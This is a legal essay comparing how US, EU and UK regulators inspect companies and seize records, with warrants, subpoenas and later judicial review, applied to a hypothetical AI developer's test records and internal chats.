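The U.S. Supreme Court took a narrower view in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest registers to any police officer on demand, and a hotel operator who refused faced up to six months in jail. The Court struck down the requirement by five votes to four. It held that hotels were not closely regulated, because many other businesses also need licences, collect taxes and meet hygiene standards. It also observed that running a hotel, unlike the four recognised trades, is not in itself dangerous to the public.

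Lower courts have been more willing to allow warrantless inspections. *Warrantless Inspections of Businesses*, by the Institute for Justice, an advocacy group critical of the practice, lists decisions that applied the exception for closely regulated industries to barbershops, funeral homes, banks and taxidermists. In 2024, however, the Tenth Circuit revived a lawsuit over such inspections by kennel owner Scott Johnson, who trained bird dogs at his homestead in Kansas. State law let inspectors arrive unannounced and charge him $200 if nobody gave them access within 30 minutes. The court listed four factors for deciding whether an industry is closely regulated: its history of warrantless inspections, how extensive and intrusive the regulation is, whether other jurisdictions regulate it similarly, and whether it would threaten public welfare if left unregulated.

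Johnson won in June 2025, when Judge Kathryn Vratil barred surprise routine inspections of boarding and training kennels without a warrant. She found that Kansas's 34 years of inspections were too short a history and that only nine states had similar regimes, according to Animallaw.info's *Johnson v. Smith* (2025), which reproduces the ruling. Kansas also conceded that training dogs is not inherently dangerous.

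### Whether AI is closely regulated

No court appears to have decided whether AI development is a closely regulated industry. The answer depends partly on what counts as the industry. The Tenth Circuit warned against defining an industry too broadly, and treated dog trainers separately from breeders because state and federal law did so. Another appeals court separated charter fishing boats from commercial fishing. A judge would therefore probably not treat a clinic's appointment chatbot and Fennick's general-purpose model as products of the same industry. Narrowing the industry to developers of the most capable models helps the government, because the case for regulating those developers is strongest.

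There is no history of warrantless inspections of AI developers, but that does not necessarily rule them out. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), the mining case, the Supreme Court said that strictly requiring such a history would produce "absurd results", since inspectors would always need a warrant in a dangerous new industry such as nuclear power. Judge Vratil asked whether kennels were a new industry when Kansas began regulating them in 1991, not whether they were new in 2025. On that approach, Congress would have a better case for warrantless inspections if it acted soon, while large AI models are still new.

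The developers' best argument is that they are not closely regulated. Most of the federal law that regulators use against them, such as the ban on deceptive practices, applies to nearly every business. In *Barlow's* the Court rejected the government's reliance on wage and hour laws, which also applied to nearly every business. Some newer rules are specific to AI, including California's 2025 law on frontier models and the federal incident-reporting mandate announced in October 2026, but they require developers to disclose information and do not subject them to routine inspections. The government also cannot use the inspection power itself as proof of close regulation, because any such power would then justify itself.

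Under *Dewey*, a dangerous industry does not need a long history of regulation for warrantless inspections to be lawful. But nuclear plants need a licence and must follow detailed federal rules, while AI developers have much less to comply with, which weakens the comparison between them.

Few other jurisdictions have AI laws that would help a regulator argue that AI development is a closely regulated industry, which can sometimes be inspected without a warrant. In *Burger*, the Supreme Court cited similar junkyard laws in 38 other states. The European AI Office has inspection powers, but American judges have compared federal and state laws, not foreign ones.

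The government's best argument for inspecting AI developers without a warrant is the danger their models could pose. Leading developers' safety policies discuss the risk that their models could help people attack computer networks or make biological weapons. A developer could reply that its model harms nobody until a customer misuses it, but the same is true of the guns a dealer sells. Courts disagree about how much weight to give danger. The Tenth Circuit reports that three other appeals courts treat it as one factor among several, while a fourth seems to require it.

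AI development is probably not a closely regulated industry in the United States today. The question is also premature, because the warrant exception for such industries applies only where a statute authorises warrantless inspections, and Congress has not passed one for AI developers. The answer could change if Congress licensed the developers of the most capable models and set detailed safety rules for them, because the industry's danger would then make up for its lack of a long history of regulation.

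A warrantless inspection programme would still have to pass the *Burger* test. The government could easily show a substantial interest in preventing the harms that developers describe, though it should bring evidence. Judge Vratil rejected Kansas's claims about animal neglect and disease partly because the state could not show that kennels contributed much to either problem. Whether the inspections were regular enough would depend mostly on how Congress wrote the statute, which could fix the number of visits a year and list the records inspectors may see. Kansas's inspection schedule passed this part of the test.

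Necessity would be much harder to show. A regulator would argue that an engineer can alter logs or delete messages in seconds, from anywhere. Los Angeles made the same argument about hotel guest registers, and the Court replied that officers can get a warrant without notifying the hotel, or guard the register until a judge rules. In Kansas, getting a warrant can take 15 minutes or less. The regulator's argument is stronger for AI, because data spread over several data centres is harder to guard than a register. But Congress could require developers to keep copies of their logs that nobody can alter, which would make surprise less important. Warrantless visits are easier to justify for checking things that leave no reliable record, such as whether the safeguards Fennick described are switched on that day.

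Congress probably could not avoid the problem by making developers consent to warrantless inspections as a condition of a licence. Kansas tried this, and Judge Vratil held that a state cannot require people to give up a constitutional right every year to keep their licence. A simpler solution is to require a warrant whenever a developer refuses entry, as Congress did for chemical-weapons inspections.

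### Demanding documents instead

A regulator can avoid most of these questions by issuing a subpoena for the records. In *Oklahoma Press Publishing Co. v. Walling* (1946), federal officials enforcing the wage laws subpoenaed newspaper publishers' records. The publishers argued that this was an unreasonable search, but the Supreme Court held that no actual search had taken place, because no official had entered the premises and the publishers could object in court before handing anything over. The officials needed a lawful purpose and a relevant demand that was not excessive, but they did not need probable cause.

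In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the FTC had ordered salt producers to stop fixing prices and later demanded reports showing that they were obeying. The Supreme Court compared an agency to a grand jury, which can investigate merely because it wants to be sure that nobody is breaking the law. The Court held that a judge should enforce such a demand if the agency has authority to make the inquiry, the demand is not too indefinite, and the information is reasonably relevant. Modern FTC cases apply much the same test.

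*Patel* added that a business must have a chance to get a neutral decision-maker to review such a demand before it faces a penalty for refusing. The reviewer need not be a judge in an ordinary court, and no review takes place unless the business objects. The Los Angeles ordinance failed because it let police arrest a hotel operator on the spot for refusing. The city could have fixed this by using administrative subpoenas, which officers can issue on a simple form without probable cause. An FTC civil investigative demand easily meets the review requirement, since the recipient can wait for the agency to sue to enforce it.

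Regulators get most company documents through administrative subpoenas. In *Patel*, the U.S. Supreme Court cited a 2002 Justice Department report that counted about 335 administrative subpoena powers across the federal executive branch. *Law Enforcement's Lochner* (Baer, 2021) describes corporate crime investigations as relying on subpoenas, audits and interrogations. Warrants are rare even where inspectors visit in person. Kansas has been able to seek administrative warrants for kennels since 2012, but by the time of Johnson's trial it had never used one for a routine inspection, and no boarding or training kennel had refused entry since 2018.

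For the same reason, the FTC did not need a judge's approval for its October 2026 demands to Anthropic and OpenAI. A similar demand to Fennick could cover the red-team transcript, the researchers' chat and the consultant's report. Fennick could object to the burden and claim privilege for the consultant's report, but it would struggle to argue that a test involving a hospital's scheduling system was irrelevant to an inquiry into a break-in at a clinic.

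The law is therefore strictest about the method regulators use least. This is reasonable because a written demand gives the company time to object and lets its own lawyers remove the privileged files. But unless the company challenges the demand, nobody independent considers whether asking for five years of internal chat is proportionate. A challenge is expensive, and the relevance test makes it hard to win.

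In April 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously let the recipient of a state subpoena challenge it in federal court before a state court had ordered compliance, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Supreme Court Paves the Way for State Investigatory Subpoena Challenges*. New Jersey had subpoenaed sensitive donor information while investigating First Choice Women's Resource Centers. King & Spalding's *Decision Analysis—First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport* (2026) explains that the demand itself harmed First Choice's First Amendment rights enough for it to sue. The justices did not decide whether the subpoena was valid. An AI developer would need to show a comparable injury, which would be difficult if the state had asked only for test results.

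### What *Chatrie* means for company records

The Supreme Court's most important recent privacy ruling, *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), also concerned records held by a technology company. Police investigating a bank robbery in Virginia had obtained a warrant requiring Google to identify phones that had been near the bank. The Court held, by six votes to three, that obtaining a user's location history from Google is a search, even if the data cover only two hours. It sent the case back for the appeals court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

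The privacy interest in *Chatrie* belonged to the phone's user, not to Google. The majority reasoned that location records reveal a person's visits to doctors, political meetings and private homes. A log of Fennick's model writing attack code reveals no such personal information, so the ruling gives Fennick little help in resisting a subpoena for its own test records.

A company could still try to build on one part of the opinion. Justice Alito argued in dissent that an order to produce documents was historically never a search, and the majority answered that the Court had already rejected that argument in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), a case about phone-location records. If some production orders are searches, a company might argue that an order for its own files is one too. Similar predictions followed *Carpenter*. *Does Carpenter Revolutionize the Law of Subpoenas?* (Kerr, 2018)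 quotes Marty Lederman's suggestion that the decision might trigger "a fundamental transformation of national subpoena practices". That has not happened for ordinary business records, and the *Carpenter* majority had said that the government could still use subpoenas in the great majority of investigations.

Justice Gorsuch's separate opinion may be more useful to companies. He would ask whether the government searched someone's "papers" or "effects", rather than what privacy people reasonably expect. A company's internal files are plainly its papers, so this approach could threaten *Oklahoma Press* if a majority adopted it. He did not say that his approach would threaten that decision, and no other justice joined his opinion.

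*Chatrie* matters more for the user conversations in an AI developer's files. The majority compared location history to emails, documents and photographs, which users regard as their own even when a company stores them. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records* concludes that the warrant requirement may extend to such material, and advises companies to follow the litigation. Chatbot conversations are a natural candidate for this protection. A conversation could therefore lack privilege, as Judge Rakoff held in the case about Claude, and the police could still need a warrant to get it.

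If a regulator demanded the full conversations of every Fennick user who had asked about hospital software, Fennick would have good reason to ask a court whether a subpoena was enough. The argument for requiring a warrant is weaker for the clinic break-in, where the customer's software agent produced most of the text. It fails for the red-team transcript, because the only person in the conversation was Fennick's tester, doing assigned work.

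## When a regulator in Europe needs a judge's permission

If Fennick turned an inspector away from its American office, the inspector would usually have to go to a judge. In Europe, that would depend on the country and on which authority had sent the inspector. Some European laws require a warrant. Where they don't, European courts accept a full review by a judge after the search instead, as long as the law also limits what the officials may do. The disagreement is mostly about how full that review must be and which records it is enough for.

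### What a national judge may check

European Commission officials came to the offices of Hoechst, a German chemical company, three times in January 1987 to look for evidence of price-fixing in plastics. Hoechst refused them entry each time because it considered the visit a search and they had no judicial warrant. The Commission imposed a penalty of 1,000 ECU (the forerunner of the euro) a day. Meanwhile, the German competition office asked a Frankfurt court for a warrant. The court refused in February because it had seen no facts to support the suspicion, but it granted a warrant at the end of March, and the officials entered on 2 April.

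In *Hoechst v Commission* (1989) the Court of Justice upheld the penalty, which had reached 55,000 ECU. It held that the right to respect for the home did not cover company premises, because the member states' laws differed too much. Companies were protected only against arbitrary or disproportionate intervention by public authorities. The Court also held that Commission officials may not force their way in. If a company resists, the Commission needs help from the national authorities, who must follow their own country's procedure, including any requirement for a warrant.

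The national judge in such a case may check that the Commission's decision is genuine and that the measures are not arbitrary or excessive, but cannot decide whether the inspection is needed. This left a gap, since it is hard to tell whether a search is excessive without knowing what prompted it.

The Court dealt with the gap in *Roquette Frères* (2002). Four years earlier, a judge in Lille had authorised a search of Roquette, a French starch manufacturer, although the Commission had not explained the basis for its suspicions. The Court held that the Commission must explain enough for the judge to see that it has reasonable grounds for suspicion. The judge may consider how serious the suspected infringement is, how the company was involved and how important the evidence sought is likely to be. But the judge may not demand the evidence in the Commission's file, partly because disclosing it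 could expose informants. A judge who finds the explanation insufficient must ask for more detail before refusing permission. Only the EU's own courts can rule on whether the Commission's decision to inspect was lawful.

The European judge therefore learns more about the suspicion than an American judge needs to for a routine inspection under a neutral schedule, but must still rely on the Commission's account of the evidence. EU legislators wrote the *Roquette* rules into Regulation 1/2003, which took effect in 2004. They also required a judge's authorisation for any Commission search of a private home, such as a director's.

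### What the European Convention requires

*Hoechst* soon looked out of date. In *Colas Est v France* (2002), ten years after its *Niemietz* ruling on the lawyer's office, the European Court of Human Rights extended Article 8 of the Convention to company premises. The case arose from raids in November 1985, when French inspectors investigating public works contracts searched 56 firms at once and took several thousand documents. A 1945 ordinance let them do this without asking a judge.

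The court accepted that officials might have wider powers over a company's premises than over a person's home. The French government still lost, because the ordinance had let inspectors alone decide the number, length and scope of the raids, without a judge authorising them first. France had already changed its law in 1986 to require a judge's authorisation.

After *Colas Est*, a country could still argue that it made up for its lack of warrants in some other way. The Czech Republic argued this in *Delta Pekárny v Czech Republic* (2014). In November 2003 the Czech competition office had inspected a bakery company that it suspected of coordinating bread prices. The company refused to let the inspectors examine some of its correspondence, and the office fined it. The company challenged the fine, and later the finding on prices, in the Czech courts. None of them examined whether the inspection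 had been necessary, or whether its length and scope had been reasonable. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation by four votes to three. It would have accepted later review in place of a warrant, but only if that review covered the facts of the inspection as well as the law.

The Court of Justice applied the same reasoning to the Commission in *Deutsche Bahn v Commission* (2015). The German railway company argued that the Commission's 2011 inspections of its premises had infringed its rights because no court had authorised them. The Court rejected this argument, holding that prior authorisation is only one factor to consider. The Commission has to give reasons for an inspection and state its subject, it can't use force against a company that resists, and the EU courts can review the whole decision afterwards on both law and fact. The Court did annul two of the three inspection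 decisions, but for another reason.

### The Portuguese emails

None of those cases settled what officials may do with a mailbox, which holds the messages of many people besides the managers under suspicion. The Grand Chamber, the 15-judge formation the Court of Justice uses for its most important cases, considered this question in *Imagens Médicas Integradas and Others*, decided on 16 July 2026.

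The Portuguese competition authority had carried out the inspections between January 2021 and March 2022, according to Slaughter and May's *Competition and Regulatory Newsletter*. In three separate cases, it suspected that companies including Imagens Médicas Integradas had coordinated the price of teleradiology, the remote reading of medical scans, for public hospitals; that the laboratory company Synlabhealth had taken part in an agreement on the price of Covid-19 tests; and that SIBS, the group that runs Portugal's Multibanco network, had abused its market power in payment processing. In each case the authority got a warrant from the Public Prosecutor's Office. Mondaq's *CJEU Clarifies Limits On NCAs’ Powers To Seize Business Emails* reports that inspectors then went through employees' company email accounts and took thousands of files.

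The companies said that only an investigating judge could authorise the seizure of their emails. Portugal's Constitutional Court had held in earlier cases that seizing emails without a judge's prior authorisation was unconstitutional, according to Observador's *Tribunal da UE valida apreensão de emails em investigação de concorrência* (2026). The specialist court hearing the companies' challenges asked the Court of Justice what EU law required.

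The case was already under way in October 2024, when the Grand Chamber ruled in another case, *Landeck*, that police generally need prior approval to access a suspect's phone. The Court then reopened the oral procedure and convened a Grand Chamber to consider whether the rule for phones also applied to work emails, which VBB's *AG Opinion in Imagens Medicas* (2025) describes as exceptional.

The Court's answer was mostly no, although it agreed with the companies on the first point. It held that emails between a company's employees and managers on its own system are "communications" under Article 7 of the EU's Charter, even if purely about business. Seizing them also affects the employees' separate right to protection of their personal data. The state therefore had to justify the seizures. The CJEU's *Monthly case law digest July 2026* (2026), the Court's own summary of its rulings, describes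 how the judges tested the justification against the Charter's four conditions.

A limit on a Charter right must have a basis in law, which here was the Portuguese competition act. It must also respect the essence of the right. The judges thought this limit did, because officials do not normally get unlimited access to people's data and may use what they take only to identify anticompetitive behaviour. Finally, the limit must serve a general interest that the EU recognises, and undistorted competition is one.

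The last condition, proportionality, decided the case. On necessity, the Court found that no less intrusive method would have been as effective. It said, in a passage Mondaq quotes, that a general ban on seizing such emails could "undermine the effective pursuit of the fight against cartels". This is convincing for cartels, whose members rarely keep formal records of their dealings. The Court found the interference proportionate even without a judge's permission, because seizures of this kind usually come with safeguards for the security, integrity and confidentiality of the data, and because EU competition legislation does not require a court to authorise an inspection of business premises.

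The second reason is weak. The Charter ranks above ordinary EU legislation, so the fact that legislators did not ask for a warrant can't show that the Charter doesn't need one. The judgment depends much more on the conditions that the Court then attached. If no court has authorised the seizure in advance:

- the law must strictly limit the authority's powers;
- the emails seized must relate to the subject of the inspection;
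- a court must be able to review the measures fully afterwards, give redress to the people whose data the officials took, and rule on whether the evidence is admissible.

The prosecutor's warrant mattered less than the parties had expected. The CJEU's press release *Inspections by a competition authority* (2026) describes the Portuguese prosecutor's office as an independent judicial authority whose approval probably helps to limit inspections, since it fixes their duration and scope. But the Court did not require such approval, and Freshfields' *Beyond or within reach* (2026) points out that even with approval, the state must still provide full review afterwards.

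The ruling sets a minimum, so member states may still require a judge's authorisation. Germany's competition office, for example, generally needs a court order to inspect, except in urgent cases. It is less clear how Portuguese courts will treat the old searches. EU law did not require a judge to authorise them, but the Constitutional Court has read the Portuguese constitution as requiring it. According to Observador, the Court of Justice also stressed that the primacy and effectiveness of EU competition law must be secured, a point the competition authority will no doubt cite. Certã's *Tribunal da UE abre porta à apreensão de e-mails profissionais* reports that Portugal has since reworded its law, so the conflict may mainly concern searches made before the change.

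### Phones and laptops

The Court made an exception for mobile phones, computers and other storage devices that belong to managers and employees. People also use these devices privately, so their contents can reveal a great deal about the owner's life. If access could seriously interfere with the owner's rights, a court or an independent administrative body must review it first.

This is the *Landeck* rule, carried over from criminal law. In *Landeck*, Austrian customs officers found 85 grams of cannabis in a parcel. Police took the addressee's phone and tried unsuccessfully to unlock it, without authorisation from a judge or prosecutor. The Court held that police may seek access to a phone even for lesser offences, but that a court or independent body must approve it first except in duly justified urgent cases. The judges in the Portuguese case were not presented with an attempt to access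 a phone, but they raised the point themselves because they could not rule out that inspectors had obtained the emails through devices of this kind.

Lawyers already disagree about what the exception covers. Freshfields reads it as applying to devices that individuals own, and regards company phones with some private use as an open question. Schönherr's *Privacy at risk in Czech dawn raids* (2026) argues that the presence of private data decides the matter, whoever paid for the phone. Matheson's *Digital dawn raids* takes a similar view, referring to "employee-owned or mixed-use devices". The Court's wording favours Freshfields, since it refers to devices belonging to managers and employees, but its reasoning favours the other two, because a person's messages to a doctor are just as private on a phone that the employer bought. Many companies also let staff use one phone for both work and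 private life.

Freshfields notes that, as the Court indicated, officials can still seal a phone under the exception and leave it unread until the independent review is complete. The inspectors keep the element of surprise, but the owner loses the phone for a while. A regulator cannot do the review itself. Schönherr argues, for example, that the chairman of the Czech competition office could not count as independent. It also argues that evidence from earlier raids is now open to challenge, since the Court was interpreting existing law.

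It is less clear whether a prosecutor can give this approval. In 2021 the Court held that an Estonian prosecutor who directed the investigation was not independent enough to authorise access to phone records. The Portuguese prosecutors were not running the competition inquiry, so they seem more independent of it. If inspectors did open personal devices, the Portuguese court will have to decide whether the prosecutors' approval was enough.

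Advocate General Laila Medina agreed in October 2025 that access to work emails needs no prior authorisation by a judge, but according to Freshfields she suggested requiring it where the data could expose individuals to criminal liability. The Court did not adopt this suggestion. Freshfields thinks it would have been hard to apply, and that seems right, because inspectors can't know whom an email incriminates until they have read it.

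At Fennick, the protection of the researchers' chat about delaying the release could depend on which device they used. The judgment concerned email, though Matheson expects the reasoning to extend to Microsoft Teams and similar tools. If the four researchers argued on the company's own messaging system, a regulator in a country without a warrant rule could probably copy the chat during an inspection and defend the copying later. If they argued on their own phones, the regulator would need independent approval before reading it. The chat would therefore be better protected outside the company's records, which is a poor incentive for a company that wants its safety disagreements on file.

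### The United Kingdom's mixed model

The Charter no longer binds the United Kingdom, but the Convention does, so *Delta Pekárny* still applies there. British law has no general rule on whether a regulator needs a warrant, and Parliament has decided the question statute by statute.

In the UK, health and safety inspectors can enter a workplace at any reasonable time without a warrant, and obstructing them is a crime. Tax inspectors can also visit business premises without a warrant, but they can't force entry, and a company risks a penalty for obstructing them only if a tribunal approved the visit beforehand. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can inspect an online service's premises after seven days' notice or with a warrant. The Competition and Markets Authority can enter business premises and ask for documents without a warrant, normally after two working days' notice, or unannounced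 if it reasonably suspects the occupier of taking part in the infringement under investigation. It needs a warrant to force its way in or to search for the documents itself. The Financial Conduct Authority and the Serious Fraud Office also apply to a court for warrants.

Inspectors who look at machinery and working conditions have the freest access, while officials who want to search through files usually need a judge's permission. It is much less clear which group a regulator would fall into if it examined both a model's safeguards and the records of their testing in one visit.

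In 2018 the Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, who enforced data protection law, was among the regulators that needed a warrant. She was investigating the use of personal data in politics, and on 7 March her office demanded access to records held by Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy in London, which missed the deadline. On 17 March newspapers published a whistle-blower's account of how the company had obtained data on millions of Facebook users.

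On 19 March Denham said publicly that she would seek a warrant. Auditors hired by Facebook were at Cambridge Analytica's offices that evening and stayed until her office asked them to leave. A High Court judge adjourned the application on 22 March and granted it the next evening. Eighteen officers then searched the offices for about seven hours, into the early morning of 24 March. When the search began, Cambridge Analytica had known for 16 days that the regulator wanted its records and for four days that it would seek a warrant.

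It is unclear whether anyone removed or deleted anything in the meantime. The judge caused only a small part of the delay. The Data Protection Act 1998 normally required the Commissioner to demand access and wait seven days before she could get a warrant, and to let the occupier be heard. A judge could waive these steps if the matter was urgent or if notice would defeat the purpose of the search. Denham started with a demand, then announced the warrant application while the company still had its servers. A confidential application on 7 March might have delayed the search by only a day.

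A bill to replace the 1998 Act was already before Parliament, and the government strengthened it after the affair. Under the Data Protection Act 2018, in force since 25 May that year, the Commissioner can demand urgent answers within 24 hours. She can also order a private company to submit to an inspection, without notice if she reasonably suspects a breach. Previously, she could impose compulsory audits only on government departments and health service bodies. A judge can grant a warrant if a company doesn't comply with an inspection order. The Act also made it a crime to destroy, hide or falsify information that the Commissioner has demanded.

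Parliament thus kept the requirement for a judge's warrant but shortened the process for getting one. The new offence may be the most useful of these changes, because it covers the hours between a demand and a search, when a company intent on obstruction would otherwise risk little by deleting files.

### Whether later review is an adequate substitute

Defenders of later review can point out that a judge who reviews an inspection afterwards knows more than one who authorises it, because the company can argue its side and the court can examine what the inspectors took. A judge asked for a warrant hears only the regulator's prediction of what inspectors will find and, under *Roquette*, cannot see the evidence behind it.

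The objection to later court review is that the investigator has already read the email by the time a court excludes it, as with a privileged memo. Review can also take years. Deutsche Bahn waited from March 2011 to June 2015 for a final ruling on its inspections. Someone also has to bring the case, but an employee whose messages are in the seized mailbox may not know that officials have read them, and the company, which does know, may prefer to settle.

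Later review must also be available in practice. After *Delta Pekárny*, the Czech legislature let companies challenge a raid in a separate action, without waiting for a final decision on the infringement, and Schönherr considers the requirement met there. Serbia is outside the EU but bound by the Convention. According to Schönherr's *Privacy at risk* (2026), the president of the Serbian competition commission alone authorises raids, and a company can challenge only the final decision in court. A company that is raided but never charged would therefore have nothing to appeal. The Serbian system is very close to the Czech one that the human-rights court condemned.

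The strongest evidence for asking a judge first is the cases regulators have lost. In 2019 the Portuguese competition authority opened a case against twelve private security companies that it suspected of rigging public tenders, and in July 2022 it found an infringement. PLMJ's *EU Competition Law* (2026) reports that in June 2024 the Lisbon Court of Appeal ruled that the emails seized from the companies that had appealed were invalid evidence, because no judge had authorised the seizure. The trial court excluded them in April 2025, and the authority closed the case in January 2026, more than six years after opening it.

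If a judge had approved the search in 2019, the authority could probably have kept the emails as evidence. By the reasoning of the July 2026 judgment, EU law did not require a judge's approval, but the authority could hardly have known that, and it lost under Portuguese law anyway. German officials routinely get court orders, which suggests that the burden is manageable. There is therefore a good case for getting a judge's approval before planned searches of company servers, even where the law doesn't require it. Approval protects the company a little, but mainly it protects the regulator's evidence. Later review is still needed either way, because only then can anyone check whether the inspectors stayed within the warrant.

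The Portuguese ruling may also matter less for safety records than for cartels. Freshfields expects its treatment of business emails to extend to tax and data protection authorities, although the interests could be weighed differently there. But the court found seizing emails necessary because cartels are hard to prove without them. A developer's tests should already be on file under the AI Act, so a regulator can ask Fennick for the red-team transcript in writing. The regulator would have a much better reason to arrive unannounced and copy mailboxes if it suspected Fennick had left the hospital test out of the documents it sent.

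## How closely judges check searches, before and after

American inspectors usually need a warrant if a business refuses them entry, while European courts often accept a full review after the search in place of a prior warrant. The protection either rule gives a company depends on how carefully judges read what investigators submit, and on what a court can still remedy once officials have the files.

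### The Utah study

*Unwarranted Warrants* (2025), by de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, is the largest study of warrants to date. It covers 33,465 applications that more than 3,200 police officers filed through Utah's electronic warrant system between March 2017 and January 2020. An officer fills in a form with a sworn account of the facts, and the system alerts the judge on call. It then records, to the second, when the judge opens the application and when the judge decides. The researchers know of no other state that records the opening time, which is needed to separate reading time from time in a queue.

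Judges approved about 93% of applications the first time and 98% eventually, excluding those officers withdrew. With withdrawals counted, the figures are about 90% and 97%, as Máximo Langer notes in a review for Jotwell. The median review took three minutes, and one in ten took a minute or less. The median refusal took nearly seven minutes. Judges seem to open an application expecting to approve it, and to slow down when something looks wrong.

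Judges who saw the early results objected that many applications are simple and that nobody needs to read every word. The researchers found that leaving out applications to test a suspected drunk driver's blood, which are short, formulaic and urgent, raised the median approval time by only 21 seconds. Excluding resubmissions added three seconds, and excluding applications that closely matched another one lowered the median slightly. The researchers also removed the standard wording, then used a language model to pick out only the facts each officer alleged. Many reviews were still too short for a judge to have read even those facts at 650 words a minute, though an ordinary adult reads about 240. The researchers concluded that judges skimmed, or did not finish, at least half of the applications they approved.

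The typical case is less alarming. The median approved application was 979 words long, the median length of the facts alone was 465 words, and the median approval took two minutes and 50 seconds. That is enough time to read the facts at an ordinary pace, but it leaves little time to question them.

More worryingly, longer applications got hardly any more attention. The correlation between length and review time was 0.07, where 1 would be a perfect match. In UConn Today's *UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform*, de Figueiredo takes this as a sign of "perfunctory reading". A few judges who left a file open for hours could have distorted the correlation. But when the researchers controlled for other factors, each extra 600 words added about a minute of review time, roughly the speed of scanning a page for key words.

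The researchers also read 231 approved warrants picked at random and found several that rested on thin grounds. In the sample, one judge took 46 seconds to approve a night-time raid without knocking, based on nearly 2,700 words of dense facts. Another took 39 seconds to approve a warrant to seize "a rose gold iPhone" that did not say whose, so read literally it covered anyone's.

### What an approval rate can show

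An approval rate of 98% is weak evidence by itself that judges review applications carelessly. Officers learn what judges will accept and have no reason to write up a search that a judge will refuse. A strict judge who deters every weak application would approve 100% of the rest, the same rate as a careless judge who signs everything. The researchers had no independent measure of how many applications deserved approval, and they could not get the text of the refused ones.

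The differences between judges are better evidence. Within the same district, some judges approved nearly every application while others approved fewer than 80%. Several officers said in interviews that they often held an application back until a more favourable judge came on duty. If officers save their weaker applications for lenient judges, the real gap in strictness is wider than the gap in approval rates.

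Judges also get little chance to improve, because they rarely learn whether a search they approved found anything or whether a trial judge later threw out the evidence.

### Regulators' warrants

Nobody appears to have published comparable figures for competition or data-protection warrants, but there is reason to expect judges to read those applications more closely. Utah built its system largely to catch drunk drivers before the alcohol left their blood, and the judge on call handles search warrants alongside bail decisions and protective orders, often late at night. A regulator planning to copy a company's servers can usually prepare for weeks and have lawyers write the application.

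The Utah data weakly suggest that judges do spend longer on such cases. Across all applications, including those refused or withdrawn, judges spent nearly two minutes more on the ones a lawyer had checked first, probably because lawyers check the complicated ones. The difference disappeared among approved applications alone. The data also leave out the few applications that officers still file in person, which tend to concern complex, high-profile investigations and are the police warrants most like a regulator's.

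Judges have sometimes refused regulators, as the Frankfurt court did over Hoechst and Judge Edison did in Texas. But such refusals attract attention because they are unusual, so they are poor evidence of what judges ordinarily do. The Utah pattern is perhaps most likely to recur in routine American inspections, where the judge has little to check beyond whether the business is due for a visit.

### The Tchenguiz warrants

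The main weakness of a warrant hearing is that only the investigators attend, and giving judges more reading time would not fix that. In March 2011 the Serious Fraud Office (SFO) was investigating events around the collapse of the Icelandic bank Kaupthing. It obtained warrants from a judge at the Central Criminal Court in London, searched the homes and offices of two property investors, the brothers Robert and Vincent Tchenguiz, and arrested both men. The judge had a written application and heard oral evidence from the SFO's case manager, so he had far more information than most judges in Utah.

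According to the High Court's summary of *Rawlinson & Hunter Trustees SA and others v Central Criminal Court* (2012), the SFO never explained to the judge who issued the warrants how the financial markets in question worked. It also misdescribed some of the transactions and left out points that weighed against a search. The High Court judges called the oral evidence "both unfair and inaccurate". They were sure the warrants over Robert Tchenguiz would have been refused if the SFO had put the case properly. The SFO accepted that the warrants over Vincent Tchenguiz had to be quashed.

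The High Court also thought that the SFO might have been able to show reasonable suspicion about some of the loans if it had started again and presented them fairly. It quashed the warrants anyway, because otherwise an investigator could mislead a judge and then repair the application in front of a higher court. This is the right rule, since a duty of candour means little if investigators lose nothing by ignoring it. A later English case, *Mills and Another, Regina (on The Application of) v Sussex Police* (2014), made the duty stricter. The court set a warrant aside because full disclosure might well have led the judge to refuse it, and did not require the challenger to prove that it would have.

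The High Court blamed the errors mostly on the SFO's lack of money and expertise. The SFO had relied on the accountants Grant Thornton, who owed duties to their own clients, and it lacked the skills to check what they told it. The High Court regretted that the judge had given no reasons for issuing the warrants, but it saw no point in asking whether he had scrutinised the application properly, because the application was so poor.

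An AI regulator could easily make the same kind of mistake. To a judge who has never heard of red-teaming, a transcript of Fennick's employee asking for and getting code to break into a hospital looks like evidence of a crime. At a warrant hearing, only the regulator can explain that testers do this on purpose. If the regulator left out that Fennick fixed the flaw before release, the judge would have no way of knowing.

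### What a court can do afterwards

If a company successfully challenges a search, a court can quash the warrant or annul the decision ordering the inspection, exclude the evidence, order the authority to return the files, or award damages. The Serious Fraud Office (2014) agreed to pay Vincent Tchenguiz and his businesses £3 million plus their reasonable costs, and it settled with his brother Robert a few days later.

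Someone who successfully challenges a search will not necessarily get the files back. In a dispute over a British tax search, a High Court judge said that the man challenging the warrant would be entitled to his documents if he won. But English police can ask a judge for permission to keep property they seized unlawfully. A December 2012 ruling, as summarised by LCCSA, a London solicitors' association, held only that police should not make that request without telling the suspects.

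American courts exclude evidence from unlawful searches, including evidence that the search led to. However, they generally admit it if the officers relied in good faith on a warrant later found invalid. If a judge approves a warrant hastily, a later court may therefore admit the evidence without reviewing whether the judge should have issued the warrant.

Courts also rarely exclude evidence. A 1983 study of 7,500 criminal cases in nine counties, cited by de Figueiredo and colleagues, found that courts excluded physical evidence in 0.69% of cases. But defendants had asked for exclusion in fewer than 5% of cases, so at least about one request in seven succeeded. This matters for AI developers because a company with a large legal budget would nearly always ask.

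The most complete European remedy came in the French supermarkets cases. In February 2017 the European Commission ordered inspections at several retail companies, including Casino and Les Mousquetaires, the group behind Intermarché, because it suspected them of exchanging commercially sensitive information. Its officials copied the contents of computers. The companies challenged the inspection decisions.

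The companies won in part in October 2020, when the General Court of the European Union found that the Commission had lacked strong enough evidence to suspect exchanges about future commercial strategy (*The General Court annuls in part the Commission's inspection decisions*, 2020). According to De Bandt's *The General Court clarified the limits of the Commission's powers*, the Commission had based that suspicion on remarks Intermarché made at a meeting open to journalists, and it could not use the corresponding documents against the companies.

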